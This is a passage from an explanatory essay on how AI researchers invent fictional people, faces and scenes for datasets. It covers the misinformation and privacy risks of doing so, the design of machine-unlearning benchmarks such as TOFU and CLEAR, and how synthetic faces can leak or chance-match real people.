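If the mayor is real, the picture is an accusation even though the researchers invented the refusal. Material described as fictional can still include real people. *Scene-Action Prompt Fusion for Coherent Text-to-Video Storytelling* (2025) describes its test stories as entirely fictional and set in imaginary places, but some of its prompts name well-known actors. The researchers say the names only help to keep characters consistent and make no claims about the real people. This defence is reasonable for the non-realistic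 stories they describe, but it wouldn't help a mayor whose face appeared in a convincing news photograph.

Inventing the mayor but keeping the real town only partly protects the real mayor. A town normally has only one mayor, so a caption that names the town and the office implicates whoever holds that office, whatever face the picture shows. Residents may notice the wrong face, but people elsewhere probably won't. During a real flood, the picture could also keep residents away from an open shelter.

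If the town is invented too, anyone who wants to misuse the picture must match it to a real flood in a real town. This may not take long, since floods are common and many school gyms look alike. People who don't mean to deceive anyone might also connect the picture with a recent flood. *NeoQA* (2025), a question-answering test based on invented news timelines, warns that some of its events may unintentionally resemble real ones.

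Only the walrus makes the picture itself hard to believe. The pictures in *What's in a Decade?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) are less obviously impossible. The software shows how a person might have looked in a photograph from another decade, such as Charlie Chaplin in the 2020s. Chen, Sun and colleagues considered such pictures perhaps less sensitive as misinformation because they are clearly anachronistic, but still wanted them clearly labeled. Labels help because the anachronism is obvious only to viewers who know when the person lived.

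The safety policy in *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with both text and images, makes a similar distinction. It bars models from generating images of non-existent political events but allows clearly fictional scenarios with obvious disclaimers. The walrus would probably qualify with a disclaimer. Only the disclaimer would show that a photorealistic picture of the invented mayor was fictional.

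### How fiction changes the expected harm

The expected harm from a picture depends on how likely each stage is and how much damage follows:

$$H = P(\text{leak}) \times P(\text{false claim}) \times P(\text{belief}) \times D$$

Here *H* is the expected harm and *D* is the damage if people believe the claim. The second probability is conditional on the picture having leaked, and the third is conditional on someone also having attached a false claim to it.

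To illustrate the formula, suppose the picture of the real mayor has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. If it leaks, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone uses it to support a false claim, and if they do, a 50 per cent chance that people believe the claim. The damage would then be 100 units, 80 to the mayor and 20 to residents who stay away from the shelter. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 units.

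If the researchers invent the mayor and the town instead, the chances that the image leaks and that people believe the false claim stay the same, but the chance that someone makes such a claim falls to 10 per cent because they have to find a flood that fits the image. If there is no harm to a mayor and only the 20 units of harm to residents remain, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.1 units, which is one twenty-fifth of the original figure. The reduction would be smaller if the false caption named a real town, since it would then accuse that town's mayor.

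Using fictional people and scenes therefore lowers the risk mainly by reducing harm to named people and by making it harder to find a false claim that an image would fit. It does little to make the images less believable, and researchers who study realistic fakes need them to be believable.

Using fictional people and scenes may also make a leak more likely, because researchers feel freer to publish the data. Dontsov and colleagues count free sharing as an advantage of synthetic faces, and a dataset that anyone can download has in effect already leaked. If the chance of a leak rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, the expected harm from the invented mayor's picture rises from 0.1 units to 1. The expected harm from the real mayor's picture is still higher, at 2.5 units, but that is 2.5 times as high instead of 25 times.

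The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't require belief, such as the humiliation of real people shown in sexualised deepfakes.

Some researchers argue that publishing their data adds little risk because forgers could produce similar material without it. *SynthForensics* (2026) is a collection of realistic synthetic videos of people. Its developers acknowledge that someone could use it to seed disinformation or create fake profiles, but they point out that the eight generators they used are already public, so an attacker could make comparable videos directly. Grebe and colleagues make a similar argument about their defamatory editing instructions, which they plan to release under a licence that forbids using them on pictures of real people. They add that withholding the instructions would prevent others from reproducing their results.

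This argument is persuasive about skilled forgers, but it isn't enough on its own to justify releasing a dataset. Forgers can also make fake pictures of real mayors, and that wouldn't justify researchers publishing such pictures. The argument is also weaker when commercial generators refuse certain requests, because a dataset may then contain pictures that a casual forger couldn't easily make.

### Real names in MiRAGeNews

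In *MiRAGeNews*, by contrast, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) started with real photographs and captions from the New York Times to train software to detect AI-generated news. They gave the captions to GPT-4 and asked it to "generate fictional captions that could be considered harmful or misleading" while keeping all the named entities, such as people, places and organisations. They then used Midjourney to produce pictures from the new captions. They chose it for its realism and its relatively lenient moderation, since other generators had stricter rules about fabricated events involving public figures.

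In that prompt, "fictional" means little more than false.

Huang and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that, although the original captions were dated, a generated caption could still very likely stand alone as disinformation about current events. Each generated picture comes with a false claim, so a forger who finds the dataset doesn't have to invent one. The claim may also damage real people and organisations. This warning about their own data is the closest any of these researchers come to the argument about ready-made stories.

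People might well believe that generated pictures and captions are real. Huang and colleagues recruited 112 students from a graduate-level course on language technology and asked them to judge whether pictures and captions were generated. Three students judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The students detected only 60.3 per cent of the generated images and 53.5 per cent of the generated captions, even though they were looking for fakes.

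The researchers kept the names so that the generated captions would stay close to the originals. This helps in training a detector, because if the genuine captions named well-known senators and the fake ones named unknown people, the software could learn to check for famous names instead of signs of generation. But Huang and colleagues did not train GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on the dataset, because using its images of real public figures that way would have violated the terms of service.

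A version with invented names and places would still have contained convincing pictures, but a propagandist would have had to rewrite the captions before using the pictures against anyone.

### Questions that need real material

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested whether image generators would illustrate false claims about the real world. They excluded fictional scenarios because they needed claims that reliable evidence could show to be false, and no evidence could show whether an invented mayor opened a shelter. Using real claims, they could compare whether a model labelled claims as false with whether it drew them. GPT-Image-2 labelled every claim as false when asked, but it fully depicted the claim in 77 per cent of tests.

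Invented pictures also can't show how common deepfakes were in an actual election. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), researchers built a detector for AI-generated images in political material. Tested on images that had actually circulated, it correctly classified 99.2 per cent of 1,057 real images and 77.9 per cent of 163 deepfakes. Fictional scenes could help train such a detector, but researchers would still need posts from the campaign to find out what voters saw.

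*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political incidents collected from social media since 2018. According to the paper, the fakes often show several people, mix real and synthetic elements, or are cartoonish memes. The collection also includes false claims that material was a deepfake. These claims are direct evidence of how people use the liar's dividend, which a dataset of invented politicians cannot provide.

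Greene and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes have to expose people to real misinformation, especially to design better defences against it. They recommend choosing low-risk topics where possible and explaining afterwards why each claim was false. They also warn against exaggerating the danger, since it is unclear how a single exposure affects later behaviour and participants often see misleading claims in everyday life.

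Researchers can also limit the added risk by reusing fakes that are already public. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested warning labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. They used AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading, so they didn't need to create new ones. The labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. However, some participants may already have seen the public images or read that they were fake. Newly invented pictures would have avoided that problem.

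## How fictional datasets are built

Many of the best-documented fictional people in AI research come from datasets that test machine unlearning. Researchers train a model on information about fictional people, try to remove some of it, and then check which questions the model can still answer. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Image generators only supply the pictures, so the results don't show whether a generator would help someone mislead the public. But the datasets contain realistic faces with names and life stories, and the way researchers build them affects what someone who obtains a copy could do with it.

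### TOFU's invented authors

The design began with text-only datasets. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 pairs in all. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants language models to forget what it says. Inventing the authors let the researchers control exactly how much a model had seen about each one.

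When GPT-4 invented people freely, they were often alike. In a trial set of 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975. Most book titles used words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and most authors had a university education and a "magical" style. This similarity could make the test unreliable, because a model with similar tendencies might guess the right answers without having learned them from the dataset.

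For the final version of TOFU, Maini and colleagues fixed each fictional author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations before GPT-4 wrote anything. They also gave it keywords from the titles of two real books in that genre. GPT-4 then chose a name to suit the birthplace, gender and birth year. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

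### Four datasets with pictures

In 2024 and 2025, four groups of researchers extended the design to images. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIUBench, and *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced MLLMU-Bench. The other two groups built CLEAR, which gives faces to TOFU's fictional authors, and PEBench.

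| Dataset | Developers | People | Pictures | Source of the pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | Ma and colleagues | 400 fictional | 400 | StyleGAN2 faces from an existing collection | 8,000 questions and answers |
| CLEAR | Dontsov and colleagues | 200 fictional | 3,770 | StyleGAN2 faces, placed in scenes by PhotoMaker V2 | 3,770 captions and TOFU's 4,000 questions |
| MLLMU-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 500 fictional, 153 celebrities | 1,153 | StyleGAN faces, with new poses from Arc2Face; celebrity photographs | 20,754 questions |
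| PEBench | Xu and colleagues | 200 fictional | 8,000 | Flux | Names and descriptions of events |

### Inventing identities

Ma and colleagues created the people in FIUBench by randomly pairing each face with a health record and a criminal history from existing datasets, a made-up phone number, and an occupation and income from a list of salaries. They excluded minors. One profile describes Gina Silva, a 31-year-old astronomer who earns $105,000 a year and has high blood pressure and a criminal record for petty larceny. If her face resembled a real woman's, the profile would link that woman to a crime.

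To build MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each face and asked for a suitable profile, including sensitive details such as salary and medical conditions. One profile, for example, describes Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist in Oslo who earns €62,000 and owns a cat named Saffron. Reviewers then checked that the picture and the profile agreed. This makes the people more coherent, but it may also let a model guess some answers, such as a person's gender or approximate age, from the picture alone.

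Xu and colleagues built PEBench by randomly pairing 75 occupations with 55 birthplaces and adding an age and a gender to each pair. They used GPT-4 to generate a name and a physical description from each combination. The birthplaces are real cities, such as Lagos, Lima and Helsinki.

Later datasets are larger. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) introduces 1,000 fictitious profiles, each with a synthetic face and a medical image of an eye. The eye images come from an existing medical dataset, so they presumably show real patients. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) describes 100,000 invented people, their households and their personal histories, using only text. Its developers screened the records for coincidences and published the validation reports.

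### Making and choosing faces

StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, made most of the faces in these datasets, each from a list of random numbers rather than a written prompt. During its training, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell generated faces from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator classifies as real.

Dontsov and colleagues generated CLEAR's faces in batches of 32 and kept the eight that the discriminator scored highest, repeating the process until they had 2,000. Another model estimated the age, gender and ethnicity of each face so that the researchers could match it to one of TOFU's fictional authors. Many of these authors were old and the pool had too few old faces, so the researchers used editing software to age some of the faces. The software often added glasses, so they ran a second edit to remove them.

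Ma and colleagues chose FIUBench's faces from a public collection of 125,754. The collection's creator had generated portraits with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, then used StyleGAN2 to turn them into more photorealistic faces. To avoid picking near-duplicates, Ma and colleagues converted each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, used an algorithm to sort the images into 400 clusters of similar faces, and took one face from each. In the main text they describe this choice as random, but in the appendix they describe taking the image at the cluster's centre.

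Clustering keeps the 400 faces different from one another, but it doesn't compare them with real people. The hand selection for MLLMU-Bench doesn't make that comparison either. Liu and colleagues picked images from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website that displays StyleGAN faces, and rejected any with visible flaws. Checking for flaws such as a distorted ear doesn't reveal whether the face matches a real person's.

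### Keeping a face the same

An image generator normally draws a different person each time, even from the same description. FIUBench avoids this problem by using only one picture of each person. One picture is enough to test whether a model has forgotten the answers attached to that picture, but not whether the model would still recognise the person in another one.

Liu and colleagues made a second picture of each fictional person with Arc2Face, a model that redraws a face in a new pose. Human reviewers checked that the result still looked like the original. The researchers use these altered pictures, along with reworded questions, to test whether forgetting extends beyond the exact material used to cause it.

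CLEAR needed many more pictures of each author. Dontsov and colleagues gave the chosen face to PhotoMaker V2, which combines a reference face with a written prompt, and generated eight candidates for every prompt. They kept the candidate that a group of fake-image detectors rated most realistic. This favours realistic pictures, which may not be the ones that best preserve the face. *MMUnlearner* (2025) reports that the visual features models learn from CLEAR can be unstable and that results on MLLMU-Bench are steadier. Changes in a face from picture to picture might be one cause, although backgrounds and clothes also vary far more in CLEAR than in MLLMU-Bench's portraits.

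Xu and colleagues considered PhotoMaker for PEBench but found that its pictures often lacked realism and recognisable faces. They used the text-to-image model Flux instead. Each prompt gave the person's name, age, gender, job, birthplace and appearance, followed by the event. It also included IMG_6105.CR2, the sort of file name a digital camera assigns, presumably to make the result look more like a photograph.

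The researchers then used FaceNet, a face recognition model, to check that a person looked the same in every scene. FaceNet turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector, and the software compares two vectors *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If it was below 0.6, the researchers regenerated the picture from a different random starting point. In one of their examples, FaceNet rejected a pair of pictures that a human judge thought showed the same person.

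Four people, including two of the paper's authors, also checked whether each of the 200 characters matched its written description. Unless all four agreed that it did, the researchers changed the random starting point and tried again.

### Inventing scenes

GPT-4 wrote PEBench's 40 events, each with a theme and enough detail to make the setting recognisable. They include jogging in a park, visiting a farm, running a marathon and attending a business meeting. Every character appears in every scene, so the scene alone can't be used to identify the character.

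These scenes would be of limited use to a propagandist, who would have to invent much more before a picture of a stranger on a farm could support a damaging claim. The media interview and the public lecture are easier to misuse, because a false caption can attribute any statement to the speaker.

CLEAR's scenes come from the biographies of its fictional authors. GPT-4 turned TOFU's questions and answers into picture prompts, sometimes awkwardly. The prompt for Jaime Vasquez, a crime writer, includes instructions to show his date of birth subtly in the background, along with "a hint of true crime elements". Other pictures combine an invented person with a real place. One shows the fictional Nigerian writer Chukwu Akabueze in a Lagos market with the city's skyscrapers behind him. In another he holds a trophy, and according to the caption he has just won the Nigerian Writers Award.

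That last caption reads like a news item. Its claim is false and nearly harmless, but a stranger who saw the picture with its caption would have little reason to suspect the writer was fictional. The dataset's people are invented, but some of its places are real.

### Writing captions and questions

Each unlearning dataset needs questions that a model can answer only if it has learned about the person. Ma and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't forget what anyone can see in a picture, such as the colour of someone's hair, because the user already has the picture. Their questions therefore cover private information such as names, addresses and medical histories. GPT-4o wrote 20 questions for each of the 400 people.

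A model might also lose one wording of a fact but retain the fact itself, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reworded version of each correct answer and five false answers in a similar style. For example, the correct answer about Carmen Montenegro, a fictional author in TOFU, is that she writes historical fiction, and a false answer is that she writes romance novels. Ma and colleagues added three reworded versions of every question to imitate someone who keeps trying to extract the information.

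Liu and colleagues wrote 14 questions about each person, seven of which come with a picture. Their tests include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. These sentences name a person, and the model has to supply details such as an occupation or a place of residence.

Language models also introduced faults. CLEAR has only 3,770 pictures for TOFU's 4,000 questions, partly because GPT's safety restrictions blocked some requests. Dontsov and colleagues also found errors in TOFU, including a fictional author with no name. MLLMU-Bench's tasks did not cover every person evenly, so *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) audited the benchmark before extending it to models that write out their reasoning.

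### Filtering for quality

Image generators fail often enough that researchers have to discard some of the output. Crowded prompts are a common cause. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of generated pictures that combine specified people, pets or objects. Pictures with one or two of these elements generally matched their prompts, but failures were noticeably more common with three.

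Xu and colleagues used automatic filters to check whether PEBench's pictures matched their event descriptions, whether backgrounds stayed consistent, and whether images were blurred, distorted or ugly. They then reviewed a tenth of the dataset by hand and found that the filters had caught 98 per cent of the pictures that people rejected.

Dontsov and colleagues compared CLEAR's synthetic faces with two collections of real photographs, CelebA and WebFace. They measured the distance between sets of images, where a lower score means greater similarity. CLEAR scored 74.4 against CelebA and 69.2 against WebFace, while the two real collections scored 62.1 against each other. By this measure, the synthetic faces differed from the real ones only slightly more than the two real collections differed from each other.

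These filters make the datasets better tests, but they also make the pictures more dangerous if someone misuses them. Dontsov and colleagues used fake-image detectors to choose among eight candidates and published the one the detectors were least likely to catch. A researcher who mainly wanted to prevent misinformation might publish the one they were most likely to catch, but a model trained on obvious fakes might behave differently with real photographs.

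### Checking what a model already knows

Ma and colleagues asked a vision-language model about 100 faces from their dataset before training it on the data, to check that it could not already give the private details paired with them. Its answers contained 3.4 per cent of those details.

How much a model appears to know depends on the measure used. TOFU's main measure of correct wording, ROUGE, is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one. The language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 before it was trained on facts about the fictional authors and 0.98 afterwards. An answer can share the question's wording and still get the fact wrong, so the first score doesn't mean that the model already knew a third of the facts. In FIUBench, one model's ROUGE score rose from 53.6 to 93.3 out of 100 during training. When GPT-4o mini judged the meaning of the answers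 instead, the same model's score rose from almost zero to 85.8.

Dontsov and colleagues generated new faces for CLEAR, so no earlier model could have been trained on them. FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench use faces that were already public. A model's training data may include one of those faces without a name, or with a different name from another dataset that used the same source. The tests in these two datasets depend on the link between face and biography, which is new.

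### Teaching the fiction and then removing it

The test itself has two stages. In the first, researchers give an existing model extra training on the fictional data. For each question, the software measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer, one word fragment at a time. The average error, or loss, is

$$L(D, w) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(v,q,a) \in D} \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log P_w(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

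Here *D* is the set of examples and *w* is the model's internal settings, or weights. Each example has a picture *v*, a question *q* and an answer *a* with |*a*| fragments. The model predicts each fragment from the picture, the question and the fragments before it. TOFU has no pictures, so *v* is left out.

If the model gives every fragment of the right answers a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives them a probability of only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps of size *η*:

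$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(D, w)$$

The symbol ∇*L* stands for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the correct answers more likely.

In the second stage, the researchers divide the data into a forget set *F* and a retain set *R*. By default, FIUBench's forget set contains 20 of its 400 people. PEBench's contains either 20 people or five events. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, uses the forget set alone and reverses the sign:

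$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \nabla L(F, w)$$

Each step now makes the correct answers about the forgotten people less likely. But the loss can rise without limit, and nothing in the formula protects the model's other knowledge. Gradient difference tries to protect that knowledge by minimising −*L*(*F*, *w*) + *L*(*R*, *w*), which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Researchers can also train the model to reply that it doesn't know, but Ma and colleagues found that this can leave the knowledge in the model.

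Researchers then compare the unlearned model with one that has learned only from the retain set. For each model, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of the false answers to a question by the probability of the reworded correct one. They use a statistical test to see whether these ratios follow the same pattern in both models. Dontsov and colleagues trained ten models on progressively larger shares of their data and found that the test's result did not change steadily as the share grew, so they switched to a different measure of distance.

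Researchers also need to check whether unlearning damages a model's knowledge of real people. For this purpose, MLLMU-Bench includes 153 celebrities, CLEAR includes 150 celebrity faces, and TOFU includes a set of real authors, none of whom are targets for forgetting. Liu and colleagues checked MLLMU-Bench's celebrity biographies against sources such as Wikipedia, so they are much less likely to spread falsehoods than an invented record attached to a real face. But MLLMU-Bench still contains photographs of real people, so the dataset as a whole is not fictional.

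### Pictures for testing human viewers

Some datasets test people's perception instead of a model's memory. In October 2026, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali released 296 generated or altered images and videos (*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*), mainly for studies of how people perceive AI-generated media. They reviewed the candidates by hand over several rounds and removed those with flaws that would immediately give them away.

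The collection includes 85 pictures in the style of security camera footage and 128 portraits of people at work, all made with the image generator Midjourney. The portraits show one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations. The researchers set this balance because Midjourney had produced a man in 73.9 per cent of 134 trial pictures when the prompt did not specify a gender. The collection also includes 56 short videos, mostly made with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, on subjects including street interviews and protests.

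Imitating poor footage was harder than expected. Kamali and colleagues asked for grainy, blurred images that looked like 1990s video, but the results were still sharper than real security footage. On a common measure of sharpness, 25 of the generated images had a median score of 649, compared with 212 for the real frames.

The other 27 items are real photographs that the researchers partly edited with Midjourney. In nine of the 25 they analysed, they replaced one person with another. In six, they replaced the background, which could put a real person somewhere they had never been. The researchers describe the people in the other three groups as synthetic but say that the edited photographs retain parts of the originals. Their terms forbid anyone to imply that the synthetic people are real, which someone using those images to spread misinformation would have to do.

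### Scenes and people for testing generators

CF-World tests image generators with scenes that contradict the rules of the real world. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) ask whether generators can work out the consequences of an altered rule or only repeat familiar pictures. The dataset contains 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, with three prompts for each.

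Suppose the subject is ice in a glass of water. The factual prompt would describe an ordinary glass with the ice floating. The second prompt would describe a world where ice is heavier than water and the cubes lie on the bottom. The third would include only the altered rule, so the generator would have to infer where the ice belongs. All the generators that Lei and colleagues evaluated scored lower on the altered worlds than on the factual prompts.

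The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the scenarios from textbook principles. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 candidates and kept the 36.4 per cent that at least two of them approved. They rejected most of the others because the outcome would not be clear in a picture or the reasoning was faulty. Vision-language models score each generated image. A generator that scores below 0.5 on the factual version of a scene gets no credit for the altered version.

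An impossible scene is hard to pass off as news only if viewers notice that it is impossible. Many people would not notice that the ice in a glass is at the bottom instead of floating. A scene based on an altered social rule might look merely unusual.

Other datasets use invented people to train or test generators. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) describes a benchmark of 10,000 fictional personas for testing whether a generator can tailor pictures to an individual. For 1,000 of these personas, the developers made a portrait and edited it repeatedly to produce a gallery of 30 images. *SynthFaces* (2026) contains 150,000 captioned pictures, about ten for each person, which implies some 15,000 invented people. Its developers used one model that favours a consistent face and another that allows more variety. PEBench's reviewers could check all 200 of their characters by eye, but checking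 15,000 would take much more work.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) includes the prompts used to invent people for a test of diffusion models. The first was used to generate "entirely synthetic human identities" with a language model, and it requires that they neither resemble a real public figure nor share one's name. It specifies faces in detail, down to the shape of the eyebrows and jaw, and rules out stereotypes and costumes. The second is for photorealistic pictures of each person, without text or logos. The ban on resemblance covers only public figures, and a language model cannot check which private people fit a face it describes.

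## How an invented person can match a real one

An image generator asked for an invented person may copy a face from its training pictures, or draw a new face that happens to look like a real person's. The invented person's biography may also match a real person's name or include details from real records.

### Copied training photographs

Memorisation is when a generative model reproduces particular training images or faces. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for it in Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model trained on 160 million pictures. They focused on pictures with many near-duplicates in the training data, because models are far more likely to memorise those. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Each image started from different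 random noise, so the results should have varied. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had memorised a picture.

They measured the difference between two pictures *a* and *b*, each made up of *d* pixel values, as

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Nasr and colleagues extracted more than a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an almost exact copy of the photograph on her Wikipedia page, with a score of 0.031 on a scale where identical pictures score 0.

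The search found only a hundred copies, even though it targeted the pictures most likely to be copied, but it used a strict definition of a copy. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable one, which they did not count as a copy because it differed from every training picture by more than 0.3. For a fictional dataset, a new picture of a real person is as much of a problem as a copy of a training picture.

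The Lotz example also shows that a name alone can lead a generator to draw a real person's face. PEBench's image prompts included each character's invented name. If the generator's training captions mention a real person with that name, the generator might draw that person. Researchers can avoid this risk by leaving names out of image prompts.

Newer generators memorise too. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) describes a stress test in which a model that uses a relative of diffusion produced images closely resembling particular training pictures, sometimes with their borders and watermarks. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports that autoregressive generators leaked more about their training data than diffusion models did. One likely reason is that an autoregressive model has more to predict for each picture. At each training step, a diffusion model works on one noisy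 version, while one of the autoregressive models had 256 sequences to predict.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of diffusion model safety. But researchers who build a fictional dataset usually start with a model that someone else has already trained. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore proposes steering the picture away from the memorised one during generation.

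### Leaked faces in synthetic datasets

StyleGAN generated most of the faces in the unlearning datasets. According to GitHub's *ffhq dataset* page, its developers trained it on all 70,000 pictures in FFHQ, a collection of real faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Nasr and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generators like StyleGAN, but their comparison used small pictures of objects and animals.

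A face generator can also reproduce a person without copying any one photograph. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021) shows generated faces that are plainly people from the training data in different poses. The training data included several photographs of some people, which gave the generator more chance to learn what they looked like.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched six synthetic datasets for faces leaked from the generators' training photographs. They used a face recognition model to compare every synthetic image with every photograph used to train its generator, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset. They found leaked faces in all six. They published only pairs that several observers unanimously agreed showed the same person.

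One of the six, GANDiffFace, took its identities from StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQ, so it is closely related to the sources of the fictional faces in unlearning datasets. Another, DCFace, leaked even though its developers had discarded images too similar to training photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel showed that copying happens but did not estimate what share of the faces had leaked.

### Resemblance by chance

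A face can also match a stranger who was never in the training data. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that a face recognition system wrongly calls the same person. The expected number of false matches is

$$E = S \times R \times f$$

where *S* is the number of synthetic faces, *R* is the number of real people compared with them and *f* is the false match rate. With 200 synthetic faces, a million real people and a rate of one in a million, the expected number is 200, or about one per face.

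Some faces will have several matches and others none. If matches are independent, the probability that a given face has at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^R \approx 1 - e^{-Rf}$$

which is about 63 per cent in this example. About 126 of the 200 faces would therefore match someone. In practice an ordinary-looking face probably matches many people and a distinctive one very few. The expected total would still be 200, but it would be concentrated in fewer than 126 faces.

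The number of matches grows with the number of people compared. At a rate of one match per million people, a search of ten million would return about ten matches for each face, and a search of eight billion would return about 8,000. Requiring a closer match would reduce these numbers, but the search would miss more real copies, especially those with a new pose or different lighting.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, show how easily chance matches can pass for memorisation. They compared nine synthetic datasets with several collections of real photographs, setting the match threshold at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, a minimum standard that the EU border agency Frontex recommends for automated border control. Five of the synthetic datasets had no connection with one of the real collections, CASIA-WebFace, yet practically every face in them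 matched at least one of its roughly 494,000 photographs. The researchers call this phantom leakage. It is expected in a collection of that size, because a false match rate of one in a thousand implies about 494 false matches per face.

The formula works less well for FFHQ. Its 70,000 photographs should produce about 70 false matches per face, so almost every face should have at least one. But when Borsukiewicz and colleagues averaged the scores of five recognition models, only 23 to 77 per cent of the faces in each synthetic dataset had a match. They had set their threshold using a different collection of photographs, and the error rate evidently did not hold for FFHQ. A calculation based on a published false match rate therefore gives only a rough estimate.

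Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found a similar result. At a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, their recognition model matched almost every synthetic image to at least one image in the training data. For datasets whose generators were trained on FFHQ, chance alone would produce about seven matches per face at that rate. The evidence of leakage in their study comes from the pairs that people recognised, not from the number of machine matches.

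### Why a machine match may not look like one

The operator of a face recognition system chooses the similarity score that counts as a match, based on how many errors they will accept. Two faces can pass that threshold without looking alike to a person. Some of the highest-scoring pairs that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel inspected did not look like matches to human observers. Others showed young children, who are hard for both people and machines to tell apart, and a few of the synthetic pictures contained no face.

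Results also vary between recognition models. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared the synthetic dataset HyperFace with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one model matched 0.3 per cent of the synthetic faces and another matched 97.4 per cent. Both used thresholds meant to give the same false match rate.

Whether a human or a machine match matters more depends on how someone uses the picture. If a false caption names a man in a small town, his neighbours will judge the likeness by eye, and the caption may persuade them to accept a weak one. If someone uses a face search engine to identify the person in the picture, the engine could return a stranger who, to a human, looks quite different from that person.

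### Separating copies from coincidences

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure that allows for ordinary resemblance. For each synthetic person, they find the most similar real person in a collection. For each real person, they find the most similar other real person in the same collection. Their score, called Scaled Overlap, is

$$SO = 100 \int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\, F_R(x)\, dx$$

where *f<sub>S</sub>* is the distribution of similarity scores for the synthetic people and *F<sub>R</sub>*(*x*) is the share of real people whose score is below *x*. The result is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic person is closer to their nearest real match than a randomly chosen real person is to theirs. A score of 50 means that the synthetic people are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and a higher score is evidence of leakage.

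Three of the nine datasets scored above 50 against real data used to build them: IDNet at 57.1, SFace2 at 68.5 and CemiFace at 93.3. In CemiFace, images 51 to 55 for each synthetic person were copies of a real photograph. Without those copies, CemiFace still scored about 89, so they were not the only cause. The leak was strongest when measured against WebFace4M, the photographs used to train the recognition model that supplied the identity for the generator to draw. A builder who checks only the generator's own training pictures could miss such a leak.

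*Vec2Face* (2024) also reports leakage in CemiFace, with 24.21 per cent of identities matching someone in WebFace4M at a similarity threshold of 0.7. It reports none in DCFace, although Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had found leaked faces there by eye. The two DCFace results can both be correct because the Vec2Face test used a fixed threshold and a different collection of real photographs.

The scores are more reassuring about CLEAR's method of drawing random faces from an existing StyleGAN2 model. SynMulti-PIE, a dataset made in much the same way with a generator trained on FFHQ, scored 22 against FFHQ. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Tinsley and colleagues compared 69,372 StyleGAN2 images with 57,094 real ones and found a little leakage. Most of the fictional faces in unlearning datasets are therefore probably not copies, but a dataset with a low average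 score can still contain a few, as the leaked faces in GANDiffFace suggest.

### Shared names

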